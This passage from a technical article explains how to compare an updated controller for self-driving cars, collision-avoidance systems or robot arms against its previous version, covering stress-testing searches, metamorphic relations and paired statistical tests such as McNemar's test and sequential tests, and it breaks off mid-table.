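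A disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting behind a bus, and the old version keeps the brakes on while the new version commands the car to pull out. The difference in commands is the same whether the bus is letting children off or has broken down. If a person drove the car in the recording, both versions can be compared with what that driver did, but other actions may also have been acceptable. Somebody still has to look at the scene, or the team needs an explicit expectation to test against, such as a metamorphic relation.

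Differences measured in open loop may also shrink once the controller's actions affect what it sees, because feedback may let it correct its errors. In the steering example, the car has moved about 6 centimetres after 0.3 seconds, and a controller that notices this can steer back. It can't do so in replay, so a difference that persists there might have lasted only a moment on the road. Other errors may not affect the outcome at all. *MoDitector* (2025), a study of which module causes a driving failure, gives the example of a perception module that misses a distant vehicle, which need not cause a crash if that vehicle doesn't affect the car's path.

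Feedback can also amplify a difference. If the new version of the table-clearing arm closes its gripper 5 millimetres higher on a cup, replay shows only a trivial change in position. In a closed-loop run, the cup may tilt when lifted, swing against a glass and knock it over. An open-loop measure can also miss the harm entirely, as average displacement error sometimes did in *ContinualDrive*. Scenarios flagged in replay are good candidates for closed-loop runs, but the team also needs to run unflagged scenarios in closed loop to learn how many new failures replay misses.

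## Searching for scenarios in which the new version does worse

A paired comparison can reveal new failures only in the scenarios a team runs. Teams usually start with scenarios they already have, such as recorded drives and situations that earlier versions handled poorly. But an update can change which situations are difficult, so teams also have to search for scenarios in which the new version does worse than the old one.

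### How a hard test becomes easy

*Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2020) describes a test in which a car changes lanes into a gap that is too small and comes too close to neighbouring cars. The developers correct the fault and rerun the test. The planner now classifies the gap as too narrow, so the car stays in its lane and passes. The test no longer checks lane changes, and the car may still cut in too closely when the gap is slightly wider.

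The researchers also demonstrated the problem with a simulated car that had to change lanes behind one other car. They varied five quantities, including both cars' speeds and the moment the lane change was triggered, to find the most difficult form of this situation. Their search used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best scenarios found so far, combines them and makes small random changes. It ran 400 simulations for each of three configurations of one driving system:

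- System A plans to stay at least 0.5 seconds behind other cars.
- System B plans for 1.2 seconds.
- System C is B with gentler speed control, a change that a team might make for passengers' comfort.

They then ran every system on the hardest scenario found for each. The table shows how many metres the car kept beyond a required safety distance. A negative number means it came too close.

| | System A | System B | System C |
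|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest scenario for A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest scenario for B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Hardest scenario for C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

Suppose B is in service and an engineer turns it into A by shortening its planned gap to 0.5 seconds so that the car can use tighter spaces. A passes B's hardest scenario with 2.6 metres to spare, but that result gives no indication that A can end up 14 metres too close in other scenarios.

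Reuse can still work. If the developers had gone from A to B to C, the old scenarios would have exposed C's fault, although the violation would have been about 3 metres instead of 4.2. Hauer and colleagues accept that engineers can reuse a test if they have reason to believe it is still a good one, for instance because the driving behaviour has not changed. Their example shows that old scenarios can lose their value, but not how often they do. A large suite would also have been more likely to catch A's fault than one scenario per system.

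A scenario that is hard for both versions can be of little use for comparing them. In the scenario hardest for B, A and B differ by only 0.2 metres, compared with 19.6 metres in the scenario hardest for A. A search for new failures should therefore run both versions and look for a large difference between them.

### Two simulators with the same disturbances

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, present a search of this kind, called differential adaptive stress testing. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes one system fail but not the other. A disturbance is any random influence on the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or a driver who swerves. The search has five steps:

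1. Set up two simulators that are identical except that one runs the new system and the other runs the old one.
2. At each time step, choose a random seed and give it to both simulators, which use it to generate their disturbances.
3. Continue each run until the system fails or time runs out. Record whether it failed, how close it came to failing, and how likely the disturbances were.
4. Combine these results into a single reward.
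5. Use the rewards so far to choose the seeds for the next attempt.

Both systems meet the same disturbances as long as they behave alike. Once they act differently, each simulator draws disturbances that fit its own situation. Both simulators also get the same new seed at every step, so an extra random draw in one shifts its random numbers only until the next step.

For the reward, let F be 1 if a system fails and 0 if it doesn't. Let d be the smallest distance by which it avoided a failure, or 0 if it failed, and let ρ be the probability (or probability density) of the disturbance at each step. With R as the reward for a failure, the total for one pair of runs is

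R × (F_new − F_old) + (d_old − d_new) + Σ (log ρ_new + log ρ_old)

Suppose R is 1,000 and a failure means hitting a pedestrian. Ignoring the last term, the total is 1,003 if the new version hits her and the old one stops 3 metres short. If both hit her, the total is 0, because the search is only for new failures. If the new version stops 1 metre short and the old one 3 metres short, the total is 2. That small reward helps guide the search towards a new failure, which pass/fail results alone would not do.

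The last term favors likely disturbances. If a pedestrian has a 5% chance of stopping abruptly in any second, each abrupt stop lowers the score by about 3 points in each simulator. Among runs in which only the new version fails, one with a single abrupt stop therefore ranks above one with three. Without this preference, a search can return mostly freak events. Lee and colleagues point out that in many domains a search can almost always reach a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment.

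The search chooses its seeds by Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree in which each branch is a sequence of seeds and records the average reward that followed each choice. At a branching point visited N times, it picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log N / n)

where Q is the average reward after that seed, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much to explore. The second part is larger for seeds with few tries, so the search doesn't settle too early on the first promising branch. When it reaches a sequence it hasn't tried before, it adds that sequence to the tree, finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the branch. Since there are far too many seeds to try them all, it also limits how many it considers at each point. With the researchers' settings, 100 visits allow about 25 different seeds.

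Replaying the best sequence of seeds reproduces the failure exactly, which is useful for debugging. But the reward favours disturbances that are bad for the new version and good for the old one, so the old version might also fail under slightly different disturbances. A team should run both versions in the same situation many more times, with fresh random seeds, before concluding that the probability of failure has risen.

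### A new aircraft system against its predecessor

Lee and colleagues tried the method on two systems that tell pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. They compared a prototype of ACAS X, the new system, with TCAS, the system it was to replace. This is a larger change than most updates, because engineers derived the internal logic of the two systems in completely different ways. But both take the same inputs and give the same kinds of output, so they can run in the same simulator. The researchers had only compiled programs and could not see their internal state, but the method doesn't need access to it.

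A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Starting positions came from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar data. The search controlled how the pilots manoeuvred, except that they always followed the system's instructions. They responded five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after each later one.

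The researchers searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best results from each, 27,000 in all. Only 28 of these, from 10 encounters, contained a near-collision when the aircraft used ACAS X. The opposite search, for near-collisions that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X, found 39 from 22 encounters.

In one of the 28 cases, both aircraft were moving towards each other vertically at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued instructions to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened its instructions in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no instruction and there was no near-collision. In other cases, TCAS prevented the near-collision by giving instructions earlier.

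ACAS X was designed to give instructions later than TCAS to reduce unnecessary alerts. In separate simulations, it alerted 52% less often than TCAS. The search therefore identified a drawback of that choice, which the designers could weigh against its benefits. The researchers judged that all of the situations would be very rare in operation, so these new failures were not necessarily a reason to reject the system.

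### Metamorphic relations

Measuring the distance between two aircraft is enough to tell whether they are too close, but many driving faults have no such simple test. Metamorphic relations avoid the need for one by comparing two runs of the same version. For example, one such relation is that adding extra spaces to a sentence should not change its label.

Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h in clear weather. Nobody can say exactly how fast it should go in fog, but fog should not make it drive faster. If it drives at 55 km/h in fog, it violates this relation. Testers call the clear-weather situation the source scenario and the foggy one the follow-up scenario.

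CoCoMagic, the method of Yousefizadeh and colleagues, combines such relations with a comparison of two versions. It creates its own scenarios, unlike DiffTest4AV, which compares outputs on existing images. The researchers used eleven relations from earlier work. Five require a car to slow down, for instance if night falls, rain begins or a pedestrian appears at the roadside. The other six require a car avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way when certain details change, such as the obstacle's size.

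A relation can be wrong. For example, a car may well need to steer further around a wider obstacle, so a tester who allows too little difference in steering will record a violation when the car does the right thing. Relations also have to be measurable, so a search can't use "drive more cautiously in rain" until someone expresses it as a speed, a braking force or a distance.

### How CoCoMagic searches

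Let E be the amount by which a version violates the relation, with a negative value if it satisfies the relation with room to spare. CoCoMagic searches for a large value of

|max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|

In the fog example, E could be the increase in speed from clear weather to fog. Some invented results show what the formula rewards:

| Old version's change in speed | New version's change in speed | Score | Result |
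|---|---|---|---|
| −4 km/h | +5 km/h | 5 | The new version has become worse |
| +8 km/h | +2 km/h | 6 | The new version has become better |
| +6 km/h | +6 km/h | 0 | Both violate the relation equally |
| −10 km/h | −2 km/h | 0 | Both satisfy the relation |

The last row shows a limit of the formula. The new version slows down much less in fog than the old one, but the score is zero because neither version speeds up.

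A test consists of a source scenario and a change to it, and CoCoMagic evolves the two in separate populations. One contains traffic situations with different weather, vehicles and pedestrians. The other contains sets of changes, such as adding a pedestrian and making it rain. The search repeats these steps:

1. Pair the members of each population with a small archive of members from the other.
2. Run both versions on each new pair and calculate the score.
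3. Give each scenario the score it achieved with its best partner, and do the same for each set of changes.
4. Reduce the score of anything too unlike the recorded scenarios.
5. Keep the best member of each population and a few others that add the most variety.
6. Combine and alter promising members to create the next generation.

Using the best partner's score keeps a scenario in the search even if most changes have no effect there. Separate populations also let the search try a promising change at several junctions, whereas a standard genetic algorithm would treat each scenario and its changes as one unit.

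The realism penalty in step 4 depends on the distance between a test and the nearest of about 800 scenarios that the researchers had recorded beforehand. This distance combines differences in weather, objects, positions and speeds. If it exceeds a set limit, CoCoMagic divides the score by

e^(6.66 × (distance − limit))

Exceeding the limit by 0.1 roughly halves the score, and exceeding it by 0.5 divides it by about 28.

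Only one of the two scenarios, the source or the follow-up, has to be close to a recorded one, so an ordinary junction can satisfy the requirement even if the changes turn it into something implausible. The recordings came from drives in a simulator, so "realistic" means similar to the simulator's normal traffic. A company could use recordings from its own fleet instead.

### What the search found in two versions of Interfuser

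The researchers tested CoCoMagic in the CARLA simulator on Interfuser, a driving system that combines camera and lidar data. The old version was the model Interfuser's developers had released. To create the new version, the researchers generated additional training data with the developers' tools and retrained the model on it. This resembles a routine update, in that nobody had planted a fault or knew how many new failures to expect.

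In one test, the car crossed a junction in clear weather with nobody in the way. The follow-up scenario added rain and a pedestrian on the crossing. The old version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained version passed close to the pedestrian without slowing enough.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared CoCoMagic with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm that used the same score. Each method had a budget of 500 evaluations and ran ten times. These are the results for the five relations about slowing down:

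| | CoCoMagic | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the tests found | 1.55 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Highest value in the distribution of scores (approximate) | 3.80 | 1.95 | 2.35 |
| Average time in hours | 7.4 | 9.0 | 8.9 |

CoCoMagic also found tests that differed from each other faster. Averaged over the search, its running count of them was 126% higher than the standard genetic algorithm's and 169% higher than random search's. But the genetic algorithm found more when the researchers counted only tests that were very unlike each other and accepted fairly small differences between the versions.

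There is no comparison with the simpler approach of searching for failures of the new version alone and then running the old version on the scenarios that caused them. Random search and a genetic algorithm with the paired score are useful baselines, but they don't show how much a team gains from running both versions throughout the search.

Making the tests more realistic also made them fewer and less severe. With the penalty alone, the tests were 7% closer to the recorded scenarios, and the search found 4% fewer. Using the penalty and also starting the search from recorded scenarios made the tests 47% closer than using neither, but the search found 34% fewer tests and their average score fell by 35%. A team that wants to fix common problems first might accept this, but one looking for rare, serious faults should also run a search without these restrictions.

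Run-to-run variation produced some false alarms. If a violation exceeded 0.2, the researchers ran the test twice more and used the median of the three results. Of CoCoMagic's 412 alarms, 53 (13%) then fell below the threshold or turned out to be invalid. The median still includes the run that raised the alarm, so some false alarms will remain. If a test exceeds the threshold by chance in 10% of runs, at least one of the two repeats will also exceed it 19% of the time, which keeps the median above the threshold. Using only new runs for the final result would avoid this bias.

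### Does a larger difference mean a worse version?

The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so a high score can mean that the new version is better or worse. In the invented fog results, the improvement scores 6 and the deterioration scores 5, so the search would rank the improvement higher. If an update fixes many faults and introduces a few, the search could use most of its 500 evaluations on tests that the new version handles better.

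This happened at least partly with Interfuser. Five of the seven example rules the researchers published describe conditions in which the retrained version did worse than the previous one, and the other two describe conditions in which it did better. The number of tests found therefore can't be used as a count of new failures.

The remedy is to remove the absolute value and maximise

max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)

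The team can then look for improvements by running a separate search with the versions swapped, as Lee and colleagues did with ACAS X and TCAS. CoCoMagic's formula is reasonable for a team that wants to understand everything an update changed, but it is a poor choice for one with only one night to find new failures.

A larger violation by the new version does not necessarily mean more danger. Suppose a relation requires a car to slow down when it starts to rain. The old version slows from 50 to 40 km/h and satisfies it. The new version already drives at 20 km/h in dry weather because the street is narrow, and it stays at 20 in the rain. It violates the relation, although it drives half as fast in the rain as the old version. Yousefizadeh and colleagues' claim that a violation confirms a safety-relevant problem is too strong for cases like this, so somebody has to check the actual speeds and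 distances in the follow-up scenario. A weaker relation, under which rain must not make the car faster, would avoid this false alarm but miss more faults.

### Rules that summarise the results

To find what the individual tests have in common, CoCoMagic passes its results to an existing method called RuleFit. RuleFit trains many small decision trees to predict the difference between the versions from features such as speed, lighting and pedestrian positions. Each path through a tree becomes a rule, such as "if the car is moving and an obstacle ahead is extremely close". A linear model then weights the rules and discards most of them. For the RuleFit analysis, the researchers kept the direction of each difference, so a positive weight means that the new version did worse.

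Their training data came from all the search methods and consisted of 1,967 tests in which the versions differed and 606 in which they did not. One published rule is that the retrained version did worse when pedestrians ahead were very close and all moving. Another is that it did better when the car was moving slowly in very dark conditions.

The rules are fairly easy to read. RuleFit kept about 29 rules on average, each with about two conditions, while the two more complex comparison models needed roughly 1,000 and 2,000. Its average prediction error was 0.71, against 0.68 and 0.67 for those models. All three errors are large compared with the average scores of 1.0 to 1.6 in the search results, so the rules miss much of what determines the size of a difference. Every test in which the versions differed matched at least one rule, but this is weak evidence that the rules explain the differences,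 because a broad rule can match many tests.

Four engineers from the driving industry rated ten of the rules, giving them an average of 4.0 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.8 for helping to decide what to test next. They were not asked whether the rules were correct. A good way to check a rule is to run both versions on newly generated scenarios that meet its conditions and on similar ones that don't. This matters because the search concentrated on scenarios with large differences, so a condition may appear in a rule only because the search kept returning to it. Other methods can use data that a team already has to map the conditions in which a version is worse.

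### Reusing earlier searches

If a team releases an update every few weeks, starting each search from nothing wastes what it learned from the last one. An early attempt to avoid this came from Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*. Their search learns a value for each possible disturbance in each situation, which estimates how likely the disturbance is to lead towards a probable failure. For a new version, it combines the values learned on k earlier versions with a set learned from scratch:

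Q(s) = w₀(s) × Q_scratch(s) + w₁(s) × Q₁(s) + … + w_k(s) × Q_k(s)

The weights w add up to 1 and depend on the situation s, so the search can rely on old experience at an ordinary crossing and largely ignore it where the new version behaves differently. The researchers also added adjustable transformations to the old values, for failures that have the same form but appear somewhere else, such as on the other side of the car.

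In one experiment, a simulated car with a blind spot approached a pedestrian crossing the road. Over ten versions, the blind spot shrank from 30 to 6 degrees. Another set of tasks used nine cars with blind spots of different sizes and directions. Corso and Kochenderfer report that transfer could improve the search's initial and final performance and shorten its training. Simply continuing to train the previous search on the new version often gave a worse final result than starting again.

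The shrinking blind spot is an easy case for reusing experience from earlier searches. It always pointed in the same direction, so any area hidden from a later version was also hidden from the earlier ones, and the experience was likely to remain relevant. An update that introduces a fault in an unfamiliar situation is harder, because no earlier search has learned to look there. The cars with different blind spots come closer to this problem. Each search also looked for failures of a single version, so a team would still have to run the old version on the results to find which failures were new. It would be sensible to do part of the search near earlier findings and start the rest afresh.

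### From one known failure to a family of tests

A team that has just fixed a fault wants to know specifically whether that fault is gone. As the lane-change example showed, rerunning the original scenario is not enough, because the car may now pass that exact test and still fail a similar one. *Bug2Scenario* describes a way to turn one failure into a set of related tests.

The method starts with the scenario, the recorded run and the type of violation. A language model proposes an explanation, for instance that a vehicle partly blocked the route and the car did not slow down. New scenarios should preserve this pattern. The language model then suggests variations in the weather, the route or the other vehicles, and ordinary code with fixed rules converts them into files that the simulator can run. Separating these tasks helps because a language model can convincingly describe a scenario that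 places a car off the road.

A reproduced violation of the same type may have a different cause. In one case, the original failure was a collision with a vehicle on the car's route. A language model given only a summary of the scenario and the label "collision" produced a scenario in which the car ran a red light. When given the pattern, it produced another collision of the original kind.

The researchers began with 30 failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that the test generator DriveFuzz had found. Six language models each wrote one variation per failure with the pattern and one without it, which gave 180 scenarios for each method. Two doctoral students took part in reviewing the runs:

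| | With the pattern | Without the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly the same cause | 65 (36%) | 53 (29%) |
| Clearly or partly the same cause | 99 (55%) | 80 (44%) |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.104), but the second row's is better supported (p = 0.011). For nine of the failures, no variation in the first round clearly reproduced the cause. Four more rounds, with 132 new scenarios and feedback from earlier attempts, did so for only three of the nine.

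These figures measure how well the scenarios preserve a failure. None of the study's four research questions covers whether the scenarios catch faults in a later version, which is what a team would use them for. The team should first run all the scenarios on the old version. Those that fail can then be used to check whether the fix works, and those that pass can be used to check whether it causes a failure in a similar situation. For example, if an update makes a car wait for vehicles that partly block its lane, some scenarios that passed before may now show it waiting forever behind a parked van.

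### Why the number of failures found is not a failure rate

A search selects scenarios because they are bad for the new version, so the share of failures among them can't be used to estimate how often the controller will fail in service. In the study of ACAS X, for example, the search found near-collisions in 10 of 2,700 encounters, or about 3,700 per million. A separate evaluation, which simulated nearly six million encounters without searching for failures, estimated the rate at about 174 per million for ACAS X and 218 for TCAS.

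The number of failures found is not a reliable way to compare versions either. The searches found 1.4 times as many near-collisions with TCAS as with ACAS X, or 2.2 times as many if each starting encounter counts only once. In the separate evaluations, the risk with TCAS was between 1.2 and 2.2 times as high, depending on the set of encounters. All these figures favour ACAS X, which Lee and colleagues found reassuring. In another comparison, failure counts and risk estimates could disagree, because forty failures might be variations on one extremely rare event while two others might both happen during an ordinary left turn.

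The count also grows as the search runs longer, and it depends on how different two tests must be to count separately. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. When Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters for failures of ACAS X alone, they found no near-collision in 82 of them. They could not tell whether those encounters were safe or the search had missed a near-collision.

To estimate an overall failure rate, a team has to run both versions on scenarios drawn in proportion to how often they occur, or correct the results mathematically for having chosen difficult ones more often. To estimate the rate of a single new failure, it can multiply how often the situation occurs by the increase in the probability of failure. The search provides neither number, so the team has to get the first from a source such as fleet records and the second from repeated runs. If cars meet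 the situation once every 50,000 kilometres and the probability of failure has risen from 0 to 20%, the update causes about one additional failure every 250,000 kilometres.

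## How many paired runs are needed

In the example with 1,000 scenarios, the updated driving controller fixed 22 failures and introduced 12. The team can't tell from those counts alone whether the update would also fix more failures than it introduced on another 1,000 scenarios from the same source. The number of runs a team needs depends on what it wants to know. Ruling out new failures, or checking each scenario category separately, takes far more runs than comparing averages.

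### McNemar's test

Suppose the update makes no difference on average. A scenario drawn at random is then as likely to be a new failure as a fixed one, so each changed result is like the toss of a fair coin. The 948 scenarios that both versions pass and the 18 that both fail favour neither version. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, therefore ignores them and looks only at how the changed results split. With b new failures, c fixed ones and n = b + c, the exact two-sided p-value is

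p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

where m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If b and c are equal, p is 1. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the update makes no difference on average.

For 12 new and 22 fixed failures, p is about 0.12. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so this is not significant evidence that the updated controller is better on average. In the stopped-bus category, with 10 new failures and none fixed, p is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

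A split of 12 to 22 would give the same p-value in a suite of 100,000 scenarios. The size of the suite affects the estimated change in the failure rate, but not the evidence about the direction of that change.

Pairing saves a lot of runs. If the team treated the old version's 40 failures and the new version's 30 as results from unrelated scenarios, the usual test would give a p-value of about 0.22. With pairing, a team needs about 2,600 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 4% to 3%, if results change as often as in the example. Without pairing, it needs about 5,300 scenarios for each version.

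The test assumes that the scenarios are independent. If the ten bus failures all came from variations of two junctions, the evidence would be closer to two results than ten, and two results in the same direction give a p-value of 0.5.

In a deterministic simulator, the ten bus scenarios fail every time, so confirming those failures doesn't require a statistical test. The p-value helps judge whether the new version would also do worse on other bus scenarios from the same source.

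### Looking in forty places

A p-value of 0.002 is weaker evidence of a change if it is the smallest from tests of 40 scenario categories. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

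The two-sided p-value for stopped buses, about 0.00195, is above this limit. A one-sided test counts only splits with more new failures than fixes, so its p-value is half as large, about 0.00098, and meets the limit. A team looking for new failures has good reason to use the one-sided test, but it must choose it before seeing the results. A team that picks the direction after seeing ten new failures would have picked the other direction after seeing ten fixes, so it has in effect done a two-sided test. Meeting the limit with that test would have taken 11 new failures and no fixes.

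The correction also hides real faults. Five new failures and no fixes give a one-sided p-value of 0.031, which is significant in a single test but far above the limit for 40 tests. A strict limit may protect the team against the wrong error, because a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time, while a missed fault around school buses could kill someone.

Some corrections are less wasteful. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. In fixed-sequence testing, the team orders the categories beforehand, perhaps by severity, and tests each at the full 5% level. If the stopped-bus category came first, five new failures and no fixes would be enough for a significant result. But testing ends at the first category without a significant result, and the team can draw no conclusions about the later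 ones.

It is often best to treat a suspicious category as a hypothesis and test it by running both versions on fresh scenarios of that kind. The team then needs only one test, with a significance threshold of 0.05. Fresh scenarios are necessary if the team noticed the category only by reading through the list of failures, because it can't know how many other patterns would have caught its attention.

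### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A team deciding about an update may want to know three things: whether the new version is better on average, whether it is at most slightly worse, and whether it has any new failures. The p-value of 0.12 answers none of these. For the first two, the team needs a range of plausible values for the change in the failure rate. An approximate 95% range is

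(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

which gives −2.1 to +0.1 percentage points in the example.

| Question | What would answer it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new version better on average? | A range entirely below zero | Unsettled |
| Is its failure rate less than 0.5 points higher? | A range entirely below +0.5 | Yes |
| Does it have any new failures? | One confirmed new failure | Yes, 12 |

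The 0.5 points in the second question is a non-inferiority margin, the largest deterioration that the team is willing to accept. Testing against a margin reverses the burden of proof, because the team starts by assuming that the new version is worse by at least the margin and can overturn that assumption only with more runs. The team should set the margin before the test, since afterward it could choose one that the results already meet.

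Suppose a team runs a much smaller test of 50 scenarios and finds two new failures and one fix. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1, so the difference is again not significant. But the range for the change in failure rate runs from about −5 to +9 percentage points. That range is rough because so few outcomes changed, but it is clearly too wide to rule out a serious deterioration. If a team accepts every update that shows no significant difference, running fewer scenarios makes it more likely to accept a worse controller.

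A margin for the average still allows large losses in one category. The example passes with a margof 0.5 points even though the failure rate around stopped buses has risen by 20 points (range about 9 to 31). A careful team therefore sets a margin for each important category. If it will release the update only when every category passes, it can test each one at the full 5%, because a single bad category blocks the release. However, a good update can easily fail one of 40 tests by chance unless each category contains many scenarios.

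### The rule of three

Suppose a team finds no new failures in N independent scenarios, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in service. If the true rate of new failures is q, the chance of this clean result is (1 − q)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ᴺ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If N paired scenarios produce no new failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the new-failure rate is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 scenarios without a new failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Bounding it at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 scenarios without a new failure. If one occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and the team needs about 47,000 scenarios in total.

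Scenarios in the CARLA study mentioned earlier took 13 minutes each on average. At that speed, one simulator would need about a year and a half to run both versions on 30,000 scenarios, though 100 simulators could finish in under a week. If one scenario corresponds to a mile of driving, even a rate of one new failure per 10,000 scenarios would mean 200 new failures a week for a fleet that covers two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025.

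The bound for a rare category is much weaker. If one scenario in 1,000 has a stopped school bus, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30 of them, and finding no new failures limits the failure rate around buses to only about 10%. Testing 3,000 different bus scenarios and finding no new failures would lower that limit to 0.1% with a tenth as many runs.

Run-to-run variation also makes it hard to get a result with no new failures. If each version fails 1% of its runs by chance, about 300 of 30,000 pairs will show an apparent new failure from this variation alone. Scenarios found by searching for failures don't count towards the required number of pairs, because they are not representative.

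### What published success rates can prove

Researchers often do only 10 to 60 runs per setting on physical robots, partly because resetting the scene takes work (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*). Even simulated manipulation tests often have too few runs to show the differences they are meant to detect.

In June 2026, an audit of five widely used manipulation benchmarks tested how many reported advances were statistically sound. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, took papers that claimed to beat the previous best policy and asked whether the published success rates were enough to prove a gain at the 5% level. These are the shares of claims that passed on four of the benchmarks:

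| Benchmark | Provably significant gains |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

The audit had to work from totals, because most papers don't publish the result of each run. Suppose a policy succeeds in 475 of 500 runs and its successor in 485. The successor may have fixed ten failures and introduced none, which would be strong evidence of progress, or it may have fixed 25 and introduced 15, which would not be significant. For each claimed gain, Jiang and colleagues calculated the most and least favourable paired tables consistent with the published totals. They counted the gain as provably significant only if every possible table would pass the test, and as inconclusive if some would pass and others would not.

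The remaining claims, about four-fifths of those on LIBERO and SimplerEnv, include both inconclusive ones and gains too small to be significant with any paired table. The missing results might still support many of these claims. The shares for RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 are higher partly because these benchmarks have fewer published results, which leaves larger gaps between scores.

The audit recommends that benchmarks require reports of the outcome of every test instance, because a paired test can then confirm much smaller gains. A team comparing two versions of its own controller should also run both on the same type of computer. When the researchers changed only the processor, the simulator's state diverged in all ten LIBERO tasks they compared, and in five of them the camera images and the robot's actions also differed.

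### Checking results as they come in

An ordinary p-value isn't valid if a team checks the results after every few runs and stops once the difference is significant, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Teams want to stop early because robot runs are expensive.

Suppose an update makes no difference on average. If the team waits for 20 changed results and then runs one two-sided McNemar test, the chance of a p-value below 0.05 is about 4%. If it tests after each changed result and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm by the 20th is about 11%, and this chance keeps rising as the team continues. Adding ten more runs because the first 20 were almost significant also raises the chance of a false alarm, but by less.

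A sequential test allows repeated checks during the experiment. Each check requires stronger evidence than a single test would, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below the set limit. The experiment can stop early if the difference between the two versions is large and continue if it is small.

### STEP

The sequential test that Snyder and colleagues developed in 2025 is called STEP. It uses only success and failure, and works as follows:

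1. The team sets a maximum number of runs per version and an acceptable chance of a false conclusion, for example 50 runs and 5%.
2. STEP spreads that 5% evenly over the runs, so another 0.1 percentage points become available at each one.
3. Before the experiment, a computer works out which combinations of successes would be unlikely if the two versions had the same success rate, whatever that rate is. At each stage it marks as many combinations for stopping as the available percentage allows.
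4. The team runs the versions in pairs and stops when the successes reach a marked combination. If that never happens, the test ends without a decision.

The researchers tried it on three tasks with real robots:

| Task | What they compared | Success rates | Runs of each | STEP's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | Two stages of one training run | 56% and 92% | 50 | After 19 |
| Clean up a spill | One policy with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | After 8 |
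| Put a carrot on a plate | The policies Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | None |

The towel task is closest to testing an update, because the better policy was the other policy trained for 70,000 more steps. STEP could have avoided 31 of the 50 runs of each policy. But the 50 runs used only five starting arrangements, ten times each, so the result is weak evidence about towels that start in other positions.

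The carrot task shows how many runs it can take to detect a small difference. If 68% and 76% were the true success rates, even an ideal sequential test would need a limit of about 500 runs of each policy to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A team that stopped at 100 runs and reported no difference could easily miss an eight-point loss.

STEP needed up to 32% fewer runs than other sequential tests. In a simulated comparison of two versions of Octo on three tasks, it needed 392 runs of each version, while two established sequential tests needed 554 and 578. The fixed plan was 1,500 runs. STEP needed 36 runs for the easiest task and 225 for the hardest, and these numbers would have been hard to predict when choosing a fixed number of runs.

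### Using partial progress

Sequential tests can also use the partial progress that pass/fail results leave out. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one called N-SCORE. It accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the task completed. The test starts with an evidence value X of 1 and updates it after each pair of runs:

X → X × [1 + ξ × (r_new − r_old)]

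Here r_new and r_old are the two scores, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the pair's weight. The method adjusts ξ for each new pair using only the results of earlier pairs. For a 5% limit, the new version counts as better once X reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

X behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that the new version is better. If it is no better, the bets don't make a profit on average, and a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however many pairs are run, so the team can check X after every pair and add runs whenever it likes. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

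With pass/fail scores and ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair multiplies X by 1.5 if only the new version succeeds and halves it if only the old version does. Pairs with equal results don't affect X, just as they don't affect McNemar's test. If the old version never succeeds alone, eight pairs in which only the new version succeeds are enough for X to reach 20.

Suppose the table-clearing arm's new version clears four of five objects in every run and the old version clears one. Neither version ever completes the task, so with pass/fail scoring X would stay at 1 however many pairs were run. If the score is the share of objects cleared, each pair multiplies X by 1.3, and the test ends after 12 pairs.

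The researchers applied the test to existing results from a study called LBM 1.0, which compared a policy with broad earlier training to one trained from scratch for each task. The tasks included separating fruit in simulation and cutting an apple on a real robot. These are the total runs each approach needed for five tasks:

| | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
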